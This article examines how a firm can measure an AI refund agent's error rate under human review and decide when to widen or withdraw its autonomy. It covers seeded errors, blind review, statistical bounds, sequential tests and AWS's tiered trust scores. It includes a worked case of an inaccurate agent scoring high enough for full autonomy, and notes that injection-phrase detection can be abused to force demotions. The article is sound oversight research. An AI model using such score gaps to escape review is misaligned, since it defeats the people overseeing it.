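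Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if he is released beforehand. Data on released defendants therefore provide little information about those whom judges detained.

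In the retailer's log, clerks approved 980 claims and stopped 20. Suppose they refused all 20, and the returned goods show that 20 of the 980 paid claims were false. An agent acting alone would have paid all 1,000. Between 2% and 4% of its payments would have been wrong, depending on how many of the 20 refused claims were false, which the log doesn't show.

An analyst might use approved claims for the same products and amounts to estimate how the refused claims would have turned out. This works only if the clerks based their decisions on facts in the record. A clerk may have refused a claim for an unrecorded reason, such as a photo that looked staged or a customer who hesitated on the phone. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to misleading evaluations, and it calculates a range of possible results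 instead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges for some of these cases. To get a single estimate, it has to assume that the recorded facts explain which cases were approved and that every kind of case had some chance of approval.

The retailer can create that chance itself by paying a random ten of the 20 refused claims and inspecting the goods. It would spend about $450 at the average claim value and learn roughly how often its clerks are right to refuse. It couldn't reasonably do the same with refusals to disclose a customer's data.

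Later claims can also differ from the logged ones for reasons unrelated to the clerks' choices. A log from February to May contains no claims for Christmas presents, which people often return without an order number. Fraudsters may also send more false claims once they realise that no person reads the small ones.

### Ten steps without a reviewer

Removing the checks can also change the agent's task. Suppose a complicated return takes ten steps, from finding the order to arranging the courier, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and a single error makes the whole case wrong, the agent completes 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of cases correctly.

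Now suppose a clerk checks every step and corrects 80% of the slips. The chance of an uncorrected slip falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the success rate rises to 0.996¹⁰, or 96%. The manager would see 96% of cases succeed and the clerk correcting only 1.6% of steps. Without the clerk, failures would rise from about 4 to 18 in every 100 cases.

Longer tasks widen the gap. Over 30 steps, the agent would succeed in 89% of cases with the clerk and 55% without. Firms have limited experience with runs this long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

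Treating errors as independent is a simplification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and uses it again, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. Suppose a customer has bought two kettles and the agent opens the wrong order. It may then correctly calculate the refund for the wrong kettle, email the wrong return label and close the wrong case. At the approval stage, the clerk corrects the order at the second step, so the agent never continues from its own mistake and the log contains little evidence of how it would behave if it did.

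The 82% figure could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Some agents detect that a later result doesn't fit and go back to fix the cause, in which case 82% is too pessimistic. To find out, the retailer has to let the agent finish some cases without correction, in a setting where its errors can't do harm.

### Finding the true error rate

The retailer can estimate the catch rate by planting errors of its own, known as seeded errors. Suppose it mixes 50 wrong refunds into the 1,000 real proposals over several weeks, and clerks catch 25. The catch rate is then about 50%, and the 20 real overrides imply about 40 real errors. The gateway must block planted refunds even if a clerk approves them. Hsu and colleagues' tests for habituated reviewers also block planted proposals before they take effect.

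If the retailer also has a set of proposals that it knows to be correct, it can measure how often clerks wrongly reject them. Rearranging the formula then gives the agent's error rate:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

With an override rate of 2%, a catch rate of 50% and 0.5% of correct proposals wrongly rejected, e is about 3%.

The estimate is accurate only if clerks catch planted errors at the same rate as real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, clerks might catch 80% of them but only 50% of the real ones, and the retailer would calculate 25 errors when there were 40. Reusing mistakes that clerks corrected at the draft stage could cause this problem, because those are by definition mistakes that clerks can spot. Clerks who know about the tests may also pay more attention, which protects customers while the tests continue but makes the measured catch rate a poor guide to the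 rate after they stop.

Blind second review gives approved claims the same check that unedited drafts need. The second clerk sees neither the agent's proposal nor the first clerk's decision. The proposal is hidden because, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) likewise cites research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to decide first.

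Checking 200 of the 980 approved claims would take the second clerk ten hours at three minutes a claim. If the clerk finds four wrong, the retailer can estimate that about 20 of the 980 are wrong. Adding the 20 that the first clerk caught gives a total of about 40. An estimate based on only four errors is imprecise, so the retailer would need a larger sample before relying on it.

A second clerk who reviews all 1,000 claims can also measure the first clerk's catch rate. If she finds 24 errors and the first clerk had caught 12 of them, the first clerk's catch rate is about half. But this assumes that the two clerks miss errors independently. If both misread the same clause in the policy, neither will find the errors that depend on it, and the estimate of the agent's error rate will be too low.

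In a shadow run, the agent decides real claims, but its decisions have no effect. Clerks settle the same claims without seeing the agent's decisions, so those decisions can't influence them. The run records how the agent handles each claim without correction, which the approval log can't show. A senior colleague should examine the disagreements, because the clerk is sometimes wrong. This review misses mistakes that the agent and clerk share, and any agreement rate, including the one from Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, counts them as successes.

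Chatrath and colleagues say their method can replay saved runs to compare oversight policies only if the review comes at the end and either accepts the result or sends it to a person. If a reviewer's intervention changes what happens next, the evaluator has to run the agent again under the new policy or simulate the process. Replay suits audits of old patient records and refund decisions on complete claims, because the information is already on file. A conversation is harder to replay because the agent might have asked the customer for a photo that the clerk never requested, and nobody knows what the photo would have shown. A simulated customer can supply an answer, but real customers may behave differently.

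Seeded errors show whether clerks are checking, blind review shows how many errors they have passed, and shadow runs show what the agent does without the clerks. A retailer that can use only one method should probably choose blind review, because it examines the agent's actual errors and needs no new software.

### When reviewers reject sound work

Results under approval can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. Clerks catch five of them and also reject 15 correct ones. The log again contains 20 overrides, but the agent's error rate is 1%, half the 2% the manager would infer.

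Review does more harm than good here if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Five wrong refunds go out and 15 customers are refused money they are owed, which makes 20 bad outcomes, compared with ten without review. In general, review reduces the number of bad outcomes only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f. As an agent improves, e shrinks, and even a low rate of rejecting good work can create more mistakes than reviewers catch. However, one kind of mistake is often worse than the other. A wrongly refused customer can complain and get her $45 later, but the retailer can't recall an email that discloses her address.

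An older medical trial suggests that people set aside good answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with access and 74% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Some doctors may have rejected correct suggestions, but others may never have received them because they asked poor questions, so the gap doesn't measure f.

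Low use of an agent's work also does not prove that reviewers think it is wrong. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analysed records from New York and found that most of the unused drafts were for messages that staff never answered. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. A clerk who has seen three bad proposals in a morning may start to reject good ones.

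The retailer should take this possibility seriously, because keeping an agent at the approval stage unnecessarily wastes the clerks' time and delays customers' refunds. But wrongly rejected proposals are much easier to find than wrongly approved ones. A senior colleague can re-examine all 20 overrides in an hour, while the errors that clerks missed are somewhere among the 980 proposals they approved.

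## How many supervised cases justify a promotion

Suppose a senior colleague has checked 250 of the agent's small refunds for damaged goods against the orders and the returns policy, and found no errors. The agent's error rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. An agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong would still handle 250 refunds without an error more than a quarter of the time. Before promoting the agent, the retailer needs to know how high the error rate could still be.

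### The rule of three

Call the true error rate e. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls as e rises. Statisticians commonly look for the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, and treat any higher rate as ruled out with 95% confidence:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so the upper bound is simply

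e ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a drug trial records no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
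| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the first row to criticise rules that let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. After only ten cases, an agent with a 25% error rate can still have the same spotless record as a perfect one. But 26% isn't the chance that the next action will go wrong, which would be one in 12, or about 8%, if every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start.

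An error in the record raises the bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying programs that learn by trial and error, gives the exact formula, which uses the beta distribution. At low error rates, replacing the 3 with a larger number gives nearly the same result.

| Errors found | Number that replaces 3 | Bound after 250 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.2% | 200 |
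| 1 | 4.7 | 1.9% | 315 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.5% | 420 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 3.1% | 515 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 4.2% | 700 |

When the supplier fixes the cause of an error, the repaired agent is a new version, and the old cases were handled by the previous one. A manager who removes the error from the record after the fix would therefore be counting cases that the new version didn't handle.

### When promotion pays

The last column uses 1.5% because that is the refund agent's break-even point. Suppose a clerk needs two and a quarter minutes to check a finished proposal, which costs $0.75 at $20 an hour. The gateway only lets the agent pay refunds under $50 alone, so a wrong one costs at most $50. Promotion saves $0.75 on every refund and adds an expected loss of up to $50 × e. At the upper bound for a clean record, it pays if

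(3 ÷ n) × $50 ≤ $0.75

so n must be at least 200. For other action types, the number of clean cases is three times the loss from an error divided by the cost of a review.

If the retailer gets 300 small claims for damaged goods a month, it needs about three weeks of error-free cases. Reviewing 300 claims costs $225. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1.5% would make four or five errors a month, which also cost about $225.

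The rule is cautious. Small refunds average $25, and if the retailer used that figure instead of $50, it would need only 100 cases. The true error rate is also likely to be well below the bound. Under the assumption that gave one in 12 above, a firm that only wanted to come out ahead on average could promote the agent after about 65 clean cases. The other 135 cases the rule requires reduce the risk of promoting an agent that was merely lucky.

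### If the assumptions fail

The figure of 200 assumes that the reviewer finds every error, that an error costs no more than the refund, and that the cases are independent.

Reviewers miss errors, as the previous section showed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" in a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and the same question applies to clerks. If clerks catch half of the agent's errors, 200 cases without an override rule out only error rates above 3%, and the retailer needs 400 to rule out rates above 1.5%. The cost comparison still holds after 200 cases, since promotion adds only the errors that clerks were catching, but it doesn't show that the agent is accurate.

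Losses can also exceed the refund. If a wrong reply contains another customer's address and the retailer puts that harm at $1,000, it needs 4,000 cases without such a leak, which is more than a year of claims. Other losses depend on how often someone can try again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, an agent has failed ten attempts at each of four steps. That record supports a 1% limit on its chance of completing the task over 169 further attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but over only ten if it keeps its progress. Similarly, a fraudster who can resume a rejected claim where it stopped is more dangerous than one who has to start over, even if the agent's test record is the same.

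Independence is perhaps the hardest assumption to meet. Suppose the courier's tracking data fails on one day in 20, and the agent gets every refund wrong on those days, so its error rate is 5%. If errors were independent, it would have about one chance in 28,000 of getting 200 cases right in a row. But at ten claims a day, 200 cases take only 20 days, and there is a 36% chance that the tracking data won't fail on any of those days. The retailer should therefore count days, products and types of customer as well as cases. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), errors can also occur together when several parts of a system depend on one model and fail with it.

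#### Running the same case again

The retailer can't get round this by running 50 old claims five times each, because the 250 results would still cover only 50 claims. Repeating claims does help find those where the agent's answer changes between runs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service, including refunds. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and two years of new releases brought only small gains in overall reliability. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also affected some models considerably. Wrong charges and refunds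 were the most common breach of the customer-service rules.

The customer-service results are a poor guide to a particular retailer's error rate, because they come from only 26 tasks and a language model judged the breaches. But they show why a single correct answer is weak evidence about a particular claim. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the chance that all of k runs succeed. An agent that handles a claim correctly 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) also samples an agent's answers repeatedly, to calculate how much a user can trust the most frequent one.

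### One count for each action type

Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 cases without an error, of which 950 are parcel-tracking replies and 50 are refunds. The bound for the whole record is 0.3%, but for the refunds alone it is 5.8%, nearly four times the break-even rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about software maintenance, where hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. Drug researchers likewise calculate separate bounds for age groups and for men and women.

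Counting cases separately for each action type raises the overall chance of a false promotion. Each test has up to a 5% chance of promoting an agent whose error rate is at the limit. If the retailer tests 20 action types and the agent is at the limit in all of them, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64%. For 100 types, Taneja and Weber put it at 99.4%, with about five false promotions expected.

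The retailer can split the 5% evenly among the 20 tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* works for any confidence level, and at this one the rule of three becomes a rule of six, so each action type needs 400 clean cases instead of 200. Whether the extra cases are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false promotion could do. If one costs a few hundred dollars before someone notices, the retailer may prefer to accept the occasional false promotion.

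### Promoting at the first good moment

A manager who recalculates the bound after every case, and promotes the agent the first time the bound falls to 1.5%, has many chances to promote it wrongly. If the agent's true error rate is exactly 1.5% and he checks only once, after 200 cases, he has a 5% chance of seeing no errors and promoting it. If he keeps checking, the agent can also pass after 315 cases with one error, 420 with two, and so on. By 1,000 cases, the chance of a false promotion has risen to about 15%.

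Waiting for 200 clean cases in a row is worse if each error only resets the counter, because every agent that is sometimes right will eventually reach 200. Taneja and Weber's system works this way. They give a formula for the average wait and treat the result as the number of human approvals their rule requires. But the formula also shows that an agent with an error rate of 1.5% will reach 200 in a row after about 1,300 cases on average, or a little over four months at the retailer.

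*The Digital Apprentice*, by the same two people, proposes judging outputs in windows that don't overlap. This prevents one lucky stretch from counting several times, but each new window still gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. The rule also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier, so an agent that never needed a correction could not meet it.

A sequential test lets the manager check after every case without raising the risk. Wald introduced the classic version in 1945, according to *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026). *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a modern form as a series of bets. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is 1.5% or more. It promotes the agent if the money reaches $20. If it hopes that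 the true rate is about 0.5%, it can set the bets like this:

- Each correct decision multiplies the money by 0.995 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.01.
- Each error multiplies it by 0.005 ÷ 0.015, or one third.

If the true error rate is 1.5%, the average multiplier is

0.985 × (0.995 ÷ 0.985) + 0.015 × ⅓ = 1

The bet is then fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches $20 to one in 20, however often the manager looks. If the error rate is higher, the bet loses money on average.

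A clean record reaches $20 after 297 cases, and each error adds about 109. Being free to check the results every day therefore adds roughly 100 cases when the agent makes no mistakes. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% will need about 660 cases on average. If the retailer instead bet everything on each case, a clean record would reach $20 after 199 cases, but the first error would leave the retailer with nothing and end the trial. Betting everything is the same as the original rule of 200 clean cases, which is safe only if the retailer doesn't start again after an error.

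*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that firms already use such tests to decide whether to release software. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same mathematics for a confidence range that remains valid after every case, so an evaluator can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

### Which error rate is good enough?

No number of clean cases can prove that an agent will never make an error, so an action should stay at the approval stage or below if even one error would be intolerable. Taneja and Weber's system never lets an agent act alone on 13 of its 33 classes of action, including deleting a code repository and changing access rights, because these actions are irreversible however clean the agent's record is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that some failures are so rare and serious that a firm will never collect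 enough cases to rule them out.

The clerks' own error rate seems a fairer standard. Suppose a blind second review of 1,000 claims that clerks settled without the agent finds 20 errors. At that observed rate of 2%, the agent would need 150 cases without an error. But the clerks' true rate could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. To be confident that the agent is no worse, the retailer should use the lower figure and require 250 cases without an error.

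Matching the clerks' error rate is still not quite the right test, because their errors may be scattered, while the agent repeats the same one until someone notices. If the clerks are careless, an agent with the same error rate may also lose more money than a review would cost. The comparison is most useful for answering a manager who demands perfection from the agent but not from his staff.

The loss a firm will accept is the better basis for the decision, and the firm can set it as a monthly budget. If the retailer will tolerate $100 a month in wrong refunds on 300 claims, the error rate must be no more than 0.67%, and showing this takes 450 supervised cases without an error. A budget also helps firms avoid the common mistake of assuming that a low error rate makes any failure unlikely. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of at least one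 failure in 1,000 actions.

Taneja and Weber suggest tolerating a 10% error rate for editing documentation, 5% for ordinary shell commands and 2% for changes to business logic. These limits require 29, 59 and 149 error-free cases, respectively. However, their own product, which they sell through the firm Pheo, applies a single threshold to every class. Another proposed cutoff is that people approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that no measurement supports it. If the other 5% were all errors, that cutoff would suit the retailer only where an error costs $15 or less.

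*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the standard for safety tests from the ratio of two losses. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm would occur once in 100 uses. If it would occur once in 10,000, she needs 92,097. Doubling the loss from an unsafe release adds far fewer tests than making the harm ten times rarer.

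A firm should set its chosen standard before it sees the results. Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum results before the test runs. Chatrath and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of patient records, froze them, and then used 375 other records to calculate the bound.

### After the model, prompt or tools change

A clean record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that changing any of them calls for a new assessment, even if the new model is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several updates and found that they can raise average accuracy while causing errors on cases that the old model got right. No single warning sign, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which cases would be affected.

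*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such regressions in models that judge search results. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of 2.3% with one prompt, which the paper calls remarkably low. A prompt that led the models through rigid steps generally produced much higher rates. Refunds are a different task, but a 2.3% regression rate would take a previously error-free agent past the 1.5% limit.

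Changes can also happen without an announcement. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made a silent change, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded cases on each update. This can preserve much of the retailer's evidence. If the new version correctly handles 1,250 old claims with known answers, the bound for similar claims is again 0.24%, and the replay takes hours instead of months. But the retailer must withhold some of those claims from the people who adjust the prompt. Otherwise they may keep changing it until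 the agent passes, and the result will be a poor guide to how the agent handles new claims.

How much new evidence the retailer needs depends on what changed. Most models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests coped well with renamed or reordered data fields, so a replay may be enough after a small change to the order system. Reworded instructions call for more evidence. A new tool that issues vouchers creates an action type with no record, so the retailer has to start counting supervised cases from zero.

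*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. For the retailer, returning refunds to the approval stage would be enough, because customers would still get their money while clerks checked the new version.

Action types with few cases may never qualify for promotion. At ten claims a month, reaching 200 clean cases takes 20 months, and the retailer will probably have changed the model several times by then. Clerks should keep handling these claims unless recorded claims can supply the missing cases.

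## How written rules promote and demote an agent

Once the retailer has enough clean cases, someone has to decide what the agent may now do. A written rule settles this in advance by stating what earns a promotion, what triggers a demotion and who has to agree. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, describes such a rule in enough detail for a reader to calculate how it would treat a good or a bad agent. AWS sells the gateway, policy engine and evaluation tools that the rule relies on. It reports no results from any deployment and does not explain how it chose the rule's numbers, which it offers as a "starting template".

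### The AWS rule

The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five measures.

| Measure | Weight | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Completing tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Respecting boundaries, using only permitted tools, avoiding hostile content |
| Consistency | 20% | Using tools in the same pattern as before |
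| Compliance | 20% | Reasoning before acting and following guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Avoiding unnecessary retries and waste |

The score determines which of four tiers the agent belongs to.

| Tier | Range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | None | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
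| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify; people review flagged anomalies |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Everything; people check only afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score five points above the bottom of the next tier for a whole window. It moves down when its score falls to the bottom of its current tier's range. It also moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate floor or the system detects an injection attack. AWS gives no figure for the floor.

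Operators' rejections cap the agent's safety mark. If operators reject 30% of its proposals, the mark cannot exceed 70. The system also mixes invented cases, called honeypots, into a small share of the traffic and checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order.

The gateway enforces the tiers from outside the agent's process. At T1, a policy that overrides any permission forbids every tool that writes, executes or deletes. Promotion removes the policy and demotion restores it. When one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their two tiers applies, so a T2 chat agent can't use a T4 payments agent to get around its own limits.

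T1 belongs to the suggestion stage of the permission ladder, while T3 and T4 are largely autonomous. T2 mixes the two, because the agent carries out low-risk writes without asking.

AWS describes promotion as slow, but it measures the time in actions rather than days. An action is probably one tool call, not a whole refund, because the system scores the outcome of every call. If a refund takes five calls, 50 actions cover ten refunds, and a full window of scores, each based on 50 actions, spans 99 actions, or about 20 refunds. The retailer gets 67 requests a day, so its agent could qualify within a working day. Even 50 complete refunds without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 6%.

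### A weak agent with a high score

AWS doesn't specify how it turns accuracy into a mark. If the mark is simply the percentage correct, an agent that gets 42 of 50 actions right scores 84 for accuracy. With perfect marks on the other four measures, its total is

0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 100 = 96

which is the entry score for full autonomy. On 300 small claims a month, an error rate of 16% means 48 wrong refunds, worth $1,200 at the $25 average. The retailer would save $225 in review costs.

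The agent could then become much less accurate before losing its tier, because its total falls to 91 only when its accuracy falls to 64%. Meanwhile, an agent that never makes a mistake but retries so often that it scores 70 for efficiency gets a total of 95.5 and stays at T3.

An inaccurate agent can still get high marks on the other measures, because they mostly concern how it works. For example, an agent that misreads the same clause of the returns policy every time is consistent, gives reasons, uses only permitted tools and needs no retries. AWS penalises overconfident failures at twice the normal rate, so this agent would lose some points, but an accuracy of 90% is still enough if the other four marks average 98.

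The average also does not show differences between action types, because AWS calculates one score per agent. The 42 correct actions could be 40 parcel-tracking replies and two refunds, with eight other refunds handled incorrectly.

A safety floor of 90 would stop an agent with a safety mark of 80 and perfect marks elsewhere, even though its total would also be 96. But the floor may miss an agent that refunds $45 to a customer who is owed nothing. The refund uses the right tool, stays under the cap and goes to the right card. It breaks no boundary, so the safety mark can stay at 100.

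The cap based on rejections is more effective. If clerks see all the proposals and reject the 16% that are wrong, the safety mark can't exceed 84 and the total falls to 92.8, too low for T4. If they catch only half the errors, the total is 94.4, still too low. However, an agent with an error rate of 8%, more than five times the break-even rate of 1.5%, would score 96.4 even if the clerks caught every mistake. The cap also works only if people see the proposals. At T3 they review only flagged anomalies, so there may be few rejections to count when the agent is considered for T4.

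### An average or separate minimums?

The retailer could instead set a minimum for each measure and require the agent to meet them all. A minimum accuracy of 98.5% would stop the agent with 84% accuracy, whatever its other scores. AWS already uses minimums in its safety floor and in the test that every new version must pass before release. A version fails that test if it makes a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case.

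A weighted average does give managers one figure to watch, and it doesn't hold back a good agent over a trivial shortfall. With five separate minimums, a good agent that has an independent 5% chance of missing each one through bad luck will miss at least one 23% of the time.

Separate minimums make most sense for failures that good performance elsewhere can't make up for. A quick refund to one customer doesn't compensate another whose address the agent has disclosed. The retailer could therefore set minimums for accuracy and safety in each action type, and use the other three measures to flag problems for investigation. It would also need a window longer than 50 actions, because one error in 50 lowers accuracy to 98%, so a minimum of 98.5% allows no errors.

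Two smaller projects avoid some of these problems. Agent Control Plane's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, an open-source policy, uses an agent's accuracy over the last 50 verdicts. At the ladder's lowest level, the agent proposes actions that don't run, and its accuracy on those proposals determines whether it may act with approval. Its record therefore covers the actions that promotion will allow. By contrast, an AWS agent at T1 can only read, so it has no record of writes when it gains permission to write.

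*Earned Autonomy*, a developer's demonstration, keeps a separate record for each action type. An agent reaches full autonomy for refunds once it has a pass rate of at least 95% over at least 12 samples. An agent with only 12 samples must pass all of them, but 12 is far too few to show that it is reliable.

### Why demotion is faster

If AWS agents both entered and left T4 at a score of 91, an agent close to that score might gain and lose full access several times a day, because one wrong action in 50 changes the score by half a point. Separate thresholds for entry and exit prevent this. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat that starts the heating at 19°C and stops it at 21°C works the same way.

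In AWS's design, an agent that has just qualified for T4 drops out only after ten more errors in its window, if its other marks don't change. Agent Control Plane instead puts the gap between promotion and demotion below the published minimum. An agent gains permission to act with approval at 70% accuracy and loses it only when its accuracy falls two percentage points below that. But over 50 verdicts, two percentage points is a single verdict, so the gap does little to stop the agent from moving back and forth.

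Demotion should be faster than promotion because a needless demotion costs far less than a serious fault can. The agent pays about 50 small refunds a day, and returning them to the approval stage costs $37.50 a day in clerks' time. A serious fault can cost up to the daily cap of $5,000, so demoting the agent for a day is worthwhile if the chance of a fault that large is above 0.75%. Evidence for demotion also arrives sooner, because one leaked address is enough to show that something is wrong, while the retailer needs hundreds of clean cases to support a promotion.

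AWS's immediate demotion covers safety and injection attacks, but a fall in accuracy leads to demotion only once it has lowered the average enough. An agent with perfect marks that suddenly got every refund wrong would make 18 errors before its total score reached 91, even if each refund counted as one action. If a refund takes five tool calls and only the payment counts as wrong, the accuracy mark never falls below 80 and the total score never falls below 95, so the agent would keep full access while getting every refund wrong.

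A separate trigger for errors would close this gap. TianPan.co's *Earned Autonomy* (2026), an engineering blog post, recommends writing a rollback trigger for every promotion, and says teams tend to neglect this because rolling back feels like admitting failure. Its examples include an error rate above 5% in an hour and an override rate that doubles within four hours. These would suit a busy agent, but the refund agent pays only about two small refunds an hour, so a single mistake would exceed the hourly limit. The retailer could count cases instead of hours, and demote the agent after three wrong refunds in any 50 or one disclosure of another customer's data.

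Fast demotion can cause trouble. AWS's system looks for known injection phrases in the agent's tool calls, so a prankster who gets such a phrase into a call might be able to trigger a demotion that sends all small refunds back to the clerks. The clerks would need just under two hours a day to check these refunds, and nobody may be there at the weekend. It would be better to block the prankster's request first and demote the agent only if there are more signs of an attack.

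When an agent's safety score falls below the minimum, AWS also reinstalls the last version that passed its release test. This helps if a new prompt caused the fault, but if the courier's tracking data is wrong, the old version will make the same mistakes and only the narrower permissions will limit the damage.

### What governments advise

Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps and using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw its access. It also recommends trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally, and protocols that automatically restrict its permissions.

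The agencies are stricter about promotion. They say that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that an agent approved for low-risk tasks should not be able to move itself on to riskier ones. An AWS agent doesn't edit its own permissions, but they widen when its score is high enough, and AWS describes no step where a person approves the change. The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, whereas an agent at T4 has full access and its actions are checked afterwards.

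Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took a broader approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). The framework describes four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, and suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, but also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so a stage for small refunds is compatible with it.

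IMDA also suggests expanding who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. The retailer could start with its most experienced clerks, give the agent only the refund tool and connect it to one sales channel. These restrictions limit the damage the agent can do in ways that a score doesn't. But neither IMDA nor the six agencies set an error rate or a number of cases at which a firm should promote an agent.

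### How Dayos and GovTech widened permissions

IMDA added more than ten case studies to its agentic AI framework in May 2026, and Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) summarises some of them. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, built an agent for its internal IT requests and sets the agent's autonomy by type of ticket. The company assesses how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether people can realistically oversee the work.

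*Dayos Featured in Singapore IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a company press release, puts 60% of tickets in the lowest-risk group. The agent resolves these alone, and the company audits its reasoning and confidence scores every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's fix for another 30%. The remaining 10% include security and permission changes, which the agent may not carry out, according to CIO Dive's *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026), also a press release. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and reports saving $121,000 a year in licences, but the saving doesn't measure how often the agent is right.

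With a classification like this, a thousand correct password resets can't qualify the agent to change permissions, although they could under AWS's rule because T4 covers everything. The retailer could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum stage for each action type and using the agent's record to decide when it moves up within that limit.

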